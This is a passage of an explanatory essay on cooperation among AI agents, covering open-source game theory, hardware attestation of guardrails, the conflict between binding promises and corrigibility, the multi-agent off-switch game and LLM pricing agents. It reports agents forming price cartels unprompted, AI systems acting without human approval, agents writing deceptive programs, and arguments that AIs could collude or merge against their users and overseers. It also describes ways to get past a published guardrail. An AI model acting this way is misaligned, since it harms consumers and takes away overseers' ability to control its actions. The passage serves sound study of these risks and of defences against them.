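*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts much of this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also settles an open question about two programs. The first defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and this symmetry means that they must act in opposite ways. Nobody can exploit the first program, so it must be the one that defects. An assistant that cooperates with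 strangers by default can therefore lose to one that requires proof before it cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues then limited how much the programs could learn about each other, using a transparency scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a program they would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every stable outcome was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

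AI agents may be poor judges of such information. Tewolde reports that in a follow-up to *CoopEval*, models generally cooperated more when told they were similar to their partner. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from relevant or arbitrary tests.

Language models can read other agents' code fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. The researchers also told some agents to write deceptive programs, and these agents used feints but didn't earn much more than their opponents.

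All of this depends on each player running the program it shows. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can replace their programs with ones that look the same but act differently, reading code doesn't change the original game's stable outcomes. If a skipper can show the other an honest program and then run a different one, showing the program doesn't commit the skipper to anything.

### Proving which program is running

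Secure hardware can show which program a computer is running. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that outsiders can't read or alter. They support *remote attestation*, a way to prove to someone elsewhere that a particular, unmodified program is running inside. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain how it works:

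1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that serves as the program's fingerprint.
2. The program runs and produces an answer.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The recipient checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published program.

The researchers used this method to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe or false content, while keeping the agent's instructions secret. They simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the guardrail, the signed document or the answer, and the check detected every one. Responses took 25–38% longer, and the computer cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

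The method has limits even when it works perfectly. Users have to trust whoever runs the hardware, which was Amazon in this test. The agent also relied on language models running elsewhere, which the attestation didn't cover. One of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail to learn how to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe.

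Several recent designs extend such checks to whole agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents attach an attested identity to their messages. This identity covers an agent's full software configuration, and other agents can check it before agreeing to work together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, tools and basic instructions with approved versions just before the agent runs. The paper tests this only in a simulation without signed reports, and the design doesn't recheck agents in other organisations that a request reaches later.

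Attestation could also make a language-model mediator easier to trust. The parties would inspect the mediator's program and instructions, then send their private limits to a model running inside secure hardware. The model would report a possible deal or report that none exists, and the program would then delete everything it had received. The parties wouldn't have to trust the operator to keep their secrets or to use the agreed program. They would still have to trust the model's judgement, because attestation can't show that a model treats both sides fairly.

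The agents also have to respond sensibly to the proof. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studied an inventor's agent that negotiates with an investor's agent. Inventors usually hold back, because an investor who has heard an idea may use it without paying. If secure hardware deletes the conversation whenever talks fail, the inventor's agent can safely reveal everything.

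The researchers ran ten models 2,000 times and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. No secure hardware was involved, and the agents only saw simulated evidence of it:

| What the agent saw | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the conversation was not protected | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was protected | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a check that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a check that failed | 0.09 |

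Every model became more guarded when the attestation check failed. When it passed, reactions varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o cut its own by about 71%. On average, an unproven claim of safety had far more effect than the proof that followed it. The proof should matter more, because anyone can make the claim. An ordinary program could protect gullible agents by checking the attestation and blocking all messages until it passes, but this wouldn't persuade a wary agent to share information.

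### From a program to its behaviour

Even flawless attestation would only prove that a particular neural network was running. The taxpayer's assistant could pass attestation and still be talked into tax fraud. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that verified hardware alone isn't enough to govern an agent.

The story's "airtight proof" would have to establish much more:

- **What counts as a breach.** Someone has to define tax fraud precisely enough for a computer to check. This is easy for an undeclared salary and hard for a dinner that was partly business.
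- **Every possible input.** The assistant must keep its promise whatever anyone says to it, including its own user (whether it should be able to refuse its user is a separate problem). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 1,000-word messages is a 1 followed by 4,000 zeros.
- **Every later version.** A software update, a new tool or a different set of instructions can change how the assistant behaves, so the proof has to cover these changes or rule them out.

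Testing can't replace such a proof. If an assistant passes a million randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is very probably below three in a million. But if 900,000 signers each ask 100 tax questions a year, that rate still allows up to 270 breaches a year. The number could be much higher, because a taxpayer who wants to cheat will look for a request that works. Duclaux and colleagues add that a program can behave well on the test questions and differently on all others. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't tell them from real use, which is doubtful for models that often recognise when they are being evaluated.

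Present methods are a long way from a proof of this kind. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed are a few lines long, yet the full formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines of Lean. The researchers say much work remains to get from such toy programs to large neural networks, and they hope research into models' internal workings will help. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation in about two months, so the labour of writing proofs may soon matter less. But if even one message can get an assistant to cheat, the claim that it never will is false, and no amount of labour can prove it.

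It may be more practical to prove something about a small program between the model and the outside world. Suppose every signer has to file tax returns through a program that holds the signing key and uses it only if the declared income matches the records of employers and banks. The program could be short enough to verify, and secure hardware could show that it is the one running. Then even if the language model made a mistake or gave in to its user, it could not file a return that contradicts those records.

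This protection covers only what is in the records, so it would miss the plumber's cash. A question like the business dinner needs judgement, which would mean relying on another fallible model. People who want to enforce an agreement this way may have to choose terms that a simple program can check. For example, a fishing fleet could limit the weight of fish landed, as measured on the harbour scales, even if it would rather ban reckless fishing.

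## Can an assistant keep its promises and still obey its user?

The assistant in *April 15, 2040* can sign the tax deal only by committing never to break it, even if its user tells it to. If engineers could build such an assistant and prove that it would keep its word, the user would have a machine that refuses orders, which much AI safety research tries to prevent.

A reader raised this objection under the story, and it also came up in a forum discussion of a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The argument is short:

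- Other people can rely on an assistant's promise only if it will keep the promise even when its user orders it not to.
- A corrigible assistant obeys that order.
- So a corrigible assistant can't make promises that others can rely on.

If users can always overrule their assistants, an assistant has no reason to trust another assistant more than it trusts that assistant's user. That would undercut one of the main hopes for cooperation between AIs, which is that software might earn more trust than people can by showing other software how it works.

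In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word broadly. He wants AI that helps people find and correct mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Such an AI doesn't have to understand its user perfectly from the start. If it has a roughly correct idea of what the user wants, it knows that the user would want the remaining errors fixed, and will help fix them.

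A promise that nobody can revoke removes that second chance. The agents in Anthropic's book market disagreed with their users about 39% of pairs of books. An assistant that understood someone's interests no better could sign away part of their income for twenty years, and would then have to defend its own mistake against the person it was supposed to serve. One commenter under the tax story is very nervous about any such exception and suggests that people think long and carefully before allowing one.

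### Refusing an order and resisting shutdown

An assistant could obey the order "Stop what you are doing" and still refuse the order "Help me break the deal." The second step of the argument doesn't distinguish between these orders.

Suppose a skipper's assistant has promised that it won't steer the boat into closed waters. If the skipper switches it off, the promise still holds, because an assistant that isn't running can't steer. But if it has promised to pay for harbour patrols every month, switching it off breaks the promise. An assistant that accepts shutdown can therefore make reliable promises only about what it won't do. The other skippers also need to know that nobody else, including the boat's own skipper, will steer it into closed waters.

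This kind of assistant would be corrigible if corrigibility only meant accepting an off switch. It would not meet Christiano's broader standard, because its user can stop it but can't redirect it.

An assistant could refuse a user's order to break a promise and still accept correction from its developer. Assistants already refuse some user requests while remaining under the control of the company that trains them. If the developer can correct the assistant, a dangerous error needn't be permanent. But everyone who relies on the assistant's promise then has to trust the developer, which could release one user or a million from a deal.

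Developers' published rules barely address what an assistant should do when its user orders it to break a promise to somebody else. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but allows it to refuse openly as a conscientious objector. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The constitution also lists keeping commitments among the ordinary norms that Claude should respect, but has no specific rule for when a user orders it to break one.

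OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' instructions, and developers' above users'. Text from outside parties has no authority by default. The spec also forbids illegal actions, whoever asks for them. Under this ranking, an assistant's promise to another party's assistant doesn't by itself outrank a later order from its user.

### Binding the person instead

A reply in the discussion of *Corrigibility* questions the first step, treating making a binding commitment and delegating to an AI as separate problems. A person who can make a binding commitment by any means can then use a fully obedient assistant to carry it out.

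Under an ordinary contract, a person can still break a promise but has to pay for doing so. Suppose Ana's assistant agrees to sell her bicycle to Ben for $160, and somebody else then offers $200. Ana tells the assistant to cancel the sale and accept the higher offer, and it obeys. If Ben has to pay $190 for a similar bicycle, he can claim the extra $30 from Ana, who still ends up $10 better off than if she had kept her promise.

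American law has long accepted that software can make such contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

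That condition leaves open when an assistant's action counts as its user's. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 2024, lets the parties settle this between themselves. If they don't, an action belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under an optional clause, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. If Ana's assistant misplaced the decimal point and sold the bicycle for $1.60, that clause would keep Ben from holding her to the sale. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

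Courts have mostly held the people behind the software responsible:

- In 2017, a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled them. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. To decide whether anyone had exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer of the trading software knew when writing it.
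- In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
- Since January 2026, a California law has prevented people who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

The test from Singapore suits a program that follows fixed rules, but not a language model, because the model's programmers never thought about the deal in question. The harder cases will probably involve a user who set a vague goal and an assistant that accepted a clause nobody foresaw.

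Contract law can support any agreement that a court can enforce at a reasonable cost, and it leaves users in full control of their assistants. It works less well for large groups. If one household's breach costs each of 10,000 others $20, none of them will sue alone, even though the total harm is $200,000. Under contract law, promises between AIs would also be no more reliable than promises between people, because enforcement still depends on whether anyone notices the breach and whether the person responsible can pay.

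Courts also release people from contracts that rest on fraud, threats or serious mistakes. An assistant that made an unbreakable promise would have to keep it even in those cases.

### Escrow and short commitments

The reply that expressed nervousness also proposed two ways to make firm commitments while staying corrigible. One is *escrow*, which means putting money or other property into a simple mechanism that releases it under set conditions and that nobody can overrule.

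The households on the private road could use this. Each pays $223 into an account controlled by a short program. If nine deposits arrive by June 1, the program pays the builder $2,000 and returns whatever is left over. Otherwise, it refunds everyone. The assistants can still obey their users completely, because no order to an assistant will get the money back.

Escrow suits agreements that involve money or digital property and depend on facts that a simple program can check. The money sits idle while in escrow, and the program can't respond to surprises. If the builder goes bankrupt on May 31, the program will still pay on June 1. The households gave up the chance to correct that error, but each knew beforehand that it could lose at most $223.

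Some formal definitions of corrigibility require that anything a corrigible AI builds also accept shutdown, and an escrow account would break this rule. Exempting it seems fairly safe as long as the mechanism is simple, because a program with three conditions doesn't make plans, and people can read the conditions before they pay.

The other proposal is to let an assistant ignore its user during a single transaction. When Ana's assistant exchanges the bicycle's ownership record for Ben's payment, either both transfers go through or neither does. If Ana could stop her assistant after the money arrived but before the record moved, Ben would risk paying without getting the bicycle. So the assistant doesn't accept orders during the few seconds the exchange takes.

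This takes almost no control away from Ana, but it only works when both sides can do their part at the same time. Longer deals have to be split into stages. The builder could repair the road in twenty sections and collect $100 after each, so neither side has more than $100 at risk. Stages suit a road better than a bridge, because a partly repaired road may be worth something. Half a bridge is worth nothing, so the last payments on it would matter far more than the first.

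Another reader asked whether these devices would be enough to keep corrigible assistants competitive. Assistants that can make firm promises for ten years will get deals that those limited to ten seconds can't, and users will be tempted to switch to them. A related worry is that AIs may one day merge into a single system to avoid conflict. An AI that has to accept shutdown by one user could hardly merge with an AI that accepts it from somebody else, or from nobody.

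### Asking everyone's permission

Another proposal keeps assistants corrigible but allows a collective agreement to be overridden only if all the people party to it consent. The reader who suggested this argued that corrigibility matters mainly because it lets people correct catastrophic errors, and that if an agreement is a catastrophe for everyone, they should all agree to end it.

This is a good rule for two companies or five countries, and it resembles the way people already amend contracts. But it prevents any party from leaving on its own, so a deal that ruins one party while the others profit will stay in force unless that party can buy its way out.

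If everyone must consent, even a harmless change becomes nearly impossible in a large group. Suppose each person independently consents to a sensible correction 99% of the time. Ten people will all consent in about 90% of cases, a hundred people in 37%, and a thousand in about one case in 23,000. A large agreement would need a lower threshold, such as a two-thirds vote, but then the majority could rewrite the terms at the minority's expense.

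The discussion of *Corrigibility* calls an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties "a bit scary", because it can't take orders from either of them. The AI could instead answer to judges. They would only have to step in when the AI went wrong, so they needn't be fast or cheap enough to enforce the treaty themselves. But somebody has to set up a court that neither party can capture, and that raises the same difficulties as setting up the treaty AI.

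### Assistants that obey the law

An assistant could also follow its user's orders unless doing so would break the law. It would then keep any promise the law protects, and people could decide through their legislature which promises to protect.

This matters for agreements because lawless agents can undermine almost any contract. Suppose two AI developers agree to share their future profits, so that neither has to rush and skimp on safety. One of them then tells an advanced agent to make its shareholders as rich as possible. The agent sets up a second agent that earns money secretly and mails cheques straight to the shareholders. The profits never appear in the company's accounts, so the other company has nothing to claim. If the other company sues anyway, the first agent could bribe or deceive the people who decide the case. Both companies can foresee this, so they would probably never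 sign the agreement.

The deal would be more likely to succeed if both companies used only law-following agents. A neutral inspector could examine the agents under a duty of confidentiality. Both companies would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding, because the law doesn't always hold an agent to its employer's contracts. They could also agree that neither would use AI in a dispute unless the other had access to the same AI. Otherwise, the company with the better AI lawyer might win however badly it had behaved.

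The instruction to treat the agreement as binding is important because breaking a contract usually isn't a crime, so an assistant that refused only to commit crimes would still help Ana cancel her sale to Ben. But an assistant that refused every breach would stop her from doing something the law allows if she compensates him.

Law-following assistants could support many kinds of long agreements, including promises to do things in the future, but they have drawbacks. Laws conflict across borders, and users could mislead an assistant about which country it is in, much as people now use VPNs to hide their location. This would help people escape a dictator's laws, but it would also let them evade good ones. People can currently break a bad law and take the consequences, but every assistant would enforce each new law on its own user, which would give legislatures a great deal of power.

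### The tax deal under each approach

Suppose again that a tax bracket has a million taxpayers, 900,000 of them must sign, and paying honestly costs each signer $5,000 a year.

An ordinary contract would do little here, because it doesn't help the authority detect fraud. The authority could revoke a signer's amnesty for past fraud only if it caught the signer cheating again.

Escrow could secure one year's payment. Each signer would deposit the extra $5,000, and the program would pass $4.5 billion to the authority once 900,000 deposits had arrived, and otherwise refund them all. The program could also protect taxpayers against Congress by returning part of the money if rates rose above an agreed ceiling. But it would have data only on income that people declare.

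An escrow deposit that signers lose if caught could deter cheating in later years. If audits catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to exceed $50,000. A signer who could otherwise earn 4% on that money would give up at least $2,000 a year, and many people don't have $50,000 to set aside.

The taxpayer in the story already makes something like a short commitment, because the assistant attaches this year's return when it signs. Signing also files the return, so the taxpayer can't change it later. But the whole country has to repeat the deal every April. Even if the deal had a 95% chance of succeeding each year, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years in a row.

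If an override required everyone's consent, the deal would be permanent in practice, because 900,000 people would never all consent. A court could hold the power to override it instead, but the government, which is a party to the deal, appoints and pays the judges.

Law-following assistants would change the problem, because tax fraud is already illegal. If every assistant refused to help with it, the authority would not need a deal. A government that can't audit millions of taxpayers might be able to inspect the few companies that build most assistants. Some people would download an open model and run it without restrictions, but the authority may be able to cope if they are few. People would still disagree about what counts as fraud.

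In the story, taxpayers can bargain for reasonable rates because they are able to cheat. In this version, law-following assistants would remove that ability and taxpayers would get nothing in return, and one Congress generally can't stop the next from raising taxes. If people want limits on tax rates in exchange for giving up evasion, they should settle those limits before the assistants become law-abiding.

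So the tax deal doesn't strictly need an assistant that makes unbreakable promises. Assistants that follow the law, with the money held in escrow, could achieve most of what the signature does in the story. Countries negotiating over emissions have fewer options because no court or legislature has authority over them, and some of their promises would have to last for decades. The conflict between commitment and corrigibility remains largely unsolved for them.

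### When assistants stop asking

One danger is that an assistant disobeys because it made a promise, but assistants can also stop deferring to people because they have made no promises to each other.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies this question using a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the original version, one AI can act at once, shut itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the AI off. Suppose an assistant believes that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its user $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100. Acting at once is worth $20 on average. If the assistant waits, a user who always judges correctly will approve the action only when it would gain money, so waiting is worth $60 on average. An assistant that is unsure what its user wants therefore has its own reason to wait for approval.

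The reason weakens if the user makes mistakes. If the user decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 60 − 100e dollars, so once e exceeds 0.4 the assistant does better by acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues derive a similar rule for an AI whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how unreliable it thinks the person is. An AI that is less certain asks more often, and one that trusts its user's judgement less asks less often.

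This can fail when there are two AIs. In the paper's main example, two countries each have an AI system that watches for cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
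| Shut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is better than acting, so each system would be corrigible on its own. If both wait, their governments can coordinate, and each gets 6. But if one system expects the other to act, it should act too, because it would get 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both outcomes are stable, and in the worse one neither system asks a human. With these numbers, a system should wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting. That threshold is low, but in a crisis, developers who plan for the worst may assume that the other side won't wait.

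Agrawal and colleagues also examine cases in which the AIs and their human supervisor all want the same result. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, AIs that would each wait alone will also wait in a group of any size. This may no longer hold if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so that an AI waits when it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An AI that expects 0.4 will ask first. If acting alongside another AI adds a guaranteed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, and it acts without asking once it believes that the other will act.

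Collective agreements don't have this additive structure. In a threshold agreement, a signature achieves nothing until enough others have signed, so the guarantee doesn't cover assistants negotiating one. It is unknown how serious the problem would be among thousands of assistants. Apart from the additive case, the analysis covers only two AIs that choose simultaneously and don't learn from experience. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could help AIs coordinate but could also let them manipulate each other.

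If both cyber-defence systems could make a binding promise to wait for human approval, neither would act alone, and each would get 6. This promise doesn't conflict with corrigibility, because an order from a system's own government counts as approval. Before a large negotiation, assistants could similarly agree that none of them will sign until its user has said yes.

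## When does agreement among agents harm people outside it?

Assistants that get their users' approval can still agree on something that hurts everyone else. Suppose ten boats fish in one bay. Each lands 10 tonnes a week, and buyers pay $4,000 a tonne. The skippers' assistants agree on a limit of 8 tonnes per boat, check each other's landings and fine anyone who exceeds it. With less fish on sale, the price rises to $5,200 a tonne.

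If the fish were dying out, the limit saves the fishery, and buyers will be better off in a few years. If fish were plentiful, the skippers have formed a *cartel*, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high. The fleet takes in $416,000 a week instead of $400,000, while buyers pay $96,000 more for the 80 tonnes they still get.

A fishery agreement and a cartel agreement could have the same text. Both require the assistants to settle on a limit, notice breaches and make promises that hold. Progress in cooperation therefore helps cartels as much as fisheries.

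Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Who bears the cost? The skippers who protect a dying fishery give up income now for their own later catch. A cartel's gain comes from its customers.
- Who had a say? Buyers with a seat in the talks could have asked for evidence that the fish were dying out.
- Are the terms public? Skippers can pin a conservation quota to the harbour wall, but a cartel usually has to hide its price floor from customers and the authorities.

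None of these questions is decisive alone. Even a good fishing quota raises the price of fish for a while, so the answer to the first question has to take into account the agreement's effects over its full duration.

AI companies now face this problem themselves. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety. Customers would wait longer for better products and the firms would face less competition, but the public might be safer. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubts the companies' sincerity because they ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates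 Risk* reports that another senior American official wants to hear more about such plans before judging them. That caution seems right, since how the law should treat these agreements depends on how long the delay lasts and who can check the reasons for it.

### Price floors by round three

AI agents can form cartels without being told to. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the task of maximising its own profit. In some groups, the agents had a private message channel and began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

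Even after every direct channel between them was removed, the agents could see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

Anthropic gives no figures for how much buyers lost. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured such losses in a simulated market with four sellers who could see past prices but couldn't communicate. Each unit cost a seller 1.00. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.33, and a monopoly would charge 2.05.

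High prices are hard to maintain in this market. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. Sellers are tempted to undercut each other just as skippers are tempted to exceed a quota, but here the public is better off if they do.

Lee used the cheapest models from four companies and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows some of the results. In the middle column, 0% means sellers earned only what they would under competition, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

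| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT agents | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 92% | 2.08 |
| One agent of each kind | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents earned little because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. Buyers did worst in that market, even though its sellers gained nothing from the high prices.

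In other experiments, the size of the price increase depended heavily on the set-up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level. With three agents the increase was 36%, but with four it fell to 11% and with five to 3%. The increase with two agents was also smaller when only one of them was patient (10%) or when one had less data about its rival's past prices (7%). Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

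Having more agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. Lee's groups of four Claude or Gemini agents kept prices high, and Anthropic saw collusion in experiments with up to eight agents.

The information agents see also affects whether they keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that set a price every round after reading their rivals' past prices could keep prices well above cost. When agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally, competition pushed prices down. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what was keeping prices up.

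### What competition law can reach

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes. A price floor that agents settle in a private chat looks very much like an agreement. It is harder to deal with agents that match each other's prices by watching a public board, since shops have always been free to look at a rival's price and charge the same.

Legal scholars sort such cases into four kinds, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls messenger, hub and spoke, predictable agent, and digital eye. A messenger is a program that carries out a cartel people have already agreed on, so it is clear who is responsible. In a hub-and-spoke case, rivals coordinate through a shared supplier. Predictable agents are programs that firms adopt separately but that react to each other in ways that keep prices up. A digital eye is a program that learns to keep prices up without anyone intending it.

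Most current cases involve competitors that share a supplier. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City sued several hotels and Cendyn, the company behind their pricing software. The software collected confidential prices and occupancy rates from the hotels and recommended room rates, which the hotels allegedly followed about 90% of the time. Prices rose even while occupancy was falling. On July 29, 2026, a federal appeals court found the guests' claim plausible, according to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). The court said that using an algorithm isn't anticompetitive in itself, but that if a person isn't allowed to gather every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm might not be either.

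Other authorities are moving in the same direction:

- The US Justice Department settled a case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. According to FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, the department believes it can seek a court order in such cases without proving that anyone shook hands. California has gone further and made the coercive use of a common pricing algorithm illegal in itself.
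- In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, as TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports. The CMA holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if somebody else built the agent, according to the law firm Bristows. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, as Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) points out.
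- The European Commission has several investigations under way but has not yet found an infringement, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm.

These cases mostly concern companies that chose to hand their data to a common supplier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that British regulators have also started to look at agents that exchange price signals or coordinate bids on their own. It is still unclear whether the law covers agents that never communicate. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, so authorities should measure outcomes. That would help them find the problem, but a court would still have to decide what each seller should have done differently.

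Blame is hard to assign too. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents opened with the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less and won more customers. Punishing whoever raised the price first would miss the sellers that profited most.

### Three tax brackets and a pot of money

An agreement can also harm a minority of the people it is supposed to serve. In *April 15, 2040*, the assistant relies on competition to stop people in any one tax bracket from cutting their taxes at the expense of the other brackets.

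To test this claim, suppose taxpayers in three brackets have $300 billion in tax relief to divide, and any two groups can impose a split on the third. The lower and middle groups agree to take $150 billion each, leaving the upper group with nothing. The upper group then offers the middle group $200 billion and keeps $100 billion for itself. Both prefer this to the first deal, so the middle group switches sides. The lower group now has nothing, but it can win over the upper group by offering it $150 billion.

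No split ends this process. If the three brackets get a, b and c, no pair can improve on the split only if

a + b ≥ 300, b + c ≥ 300 and a + c ≥ 300.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 900, so the three brackets would need at least 450 in total, but they have only 300. Even an equal split of 100 each fails, because any two brackets could take 150 each instead.

The assistant is therefore right that no coalition is secure, but competition undermines a deal that includes everyone just as easily. Tax returns also have a deadline, so the talks have to end, and competition doesn't protect whichever bracket is losing when they do.

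The claim has a bigger problem in the story, where signatures are unbreakable. If the lower and middle brackets sign a binding deal first, no offer from the upper bracket can draw either of them away. The brackets then compete to sign first, and the one with the slowest assistants is likely to be left out.

The rule that 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket must sign protects the brackets in the story. Two brackets can't impose anything on the third, and they get nothing if they walk out. Any split that gives every bracket something is therefore stable, whether it is 100 each or 298, 1 and 1. Bargaining still decides how much each bracket gets.

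Separate thresholds also make failure more likely. The United States has seven federal income tax brackets. If each independently had an 80% chance of reaching its 90% threshold, all seven would succeed only about 21% of the time.

The rule protects tax brackets, but many minorities don't have a bracket of their own. Suppose 80,000 of the million taxpayers in one bracket are self-employed. Congress drafts a version of the deal that removes a deduction worth $2,300 to each of them and gives $200 to each of the other 920,000. The losses and gains both total $184 million. If everyone who gains signs, the deal passes the 90% threshold without any signatures from the self-employed. Congress can then change their taxes even though they haven't promised anything.

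Organisers could give the self-employed a threshold of their own. But parents, pensioners and border commuters could ask for one too, and each new veto makes the deal harder to reach. Organisers could also forbid terms that leave people who don't sign worse off than they would be with no deal. This works well if everyone can see what would happen without a deal. But in the tax story the government would collapse without one, so almost any terms look good by comparison.

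### When the outsiders are the agents' own users

Agents could also cooperate against the people they work for. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this since the 2000s, thinks AIs may be able to cooperate much more easily than people can. Dai (2008) points out in *trade or merge?* that two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and enforcement. A merger avoids some of that, but managers and staff may then pursue their own interests. Two AIs might avoid both problems by creating a third AI that serves the goals of both.

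In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves, and so would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protect people. This was an objection to the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with people. Dai's argument is speculative, since nobody knows how to merge the goals of two language models. But even without merging, AIs can make side deals that their users would reject.

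Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can make such collusion difficult. As *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument, collusion is easiest when a few similar agents can talk freely, interact repeatedly and watch each other's actions, and when it can succeed without all of them taking part. Designers can therefore use many different systems, restrict their communication, give them single tasks, and arrange things so that one defector exposes the rest.

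Suppose 20 AI auditors check a plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting a problem that the others want to hide. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%. The protection therefore comes much more from differences between the auditors than from their number.

Critics replied that twenty AIs much cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that designers can make AIs differ on purpose. Neither side can settle the disagreement by argument alone, because the answer depends on how different the systems are and how well people control what passes between them.

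Recent incidents suggest that developers often don't create the conditions Drexler recommends. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reviews three of them for the Cooperative AI Foundation:

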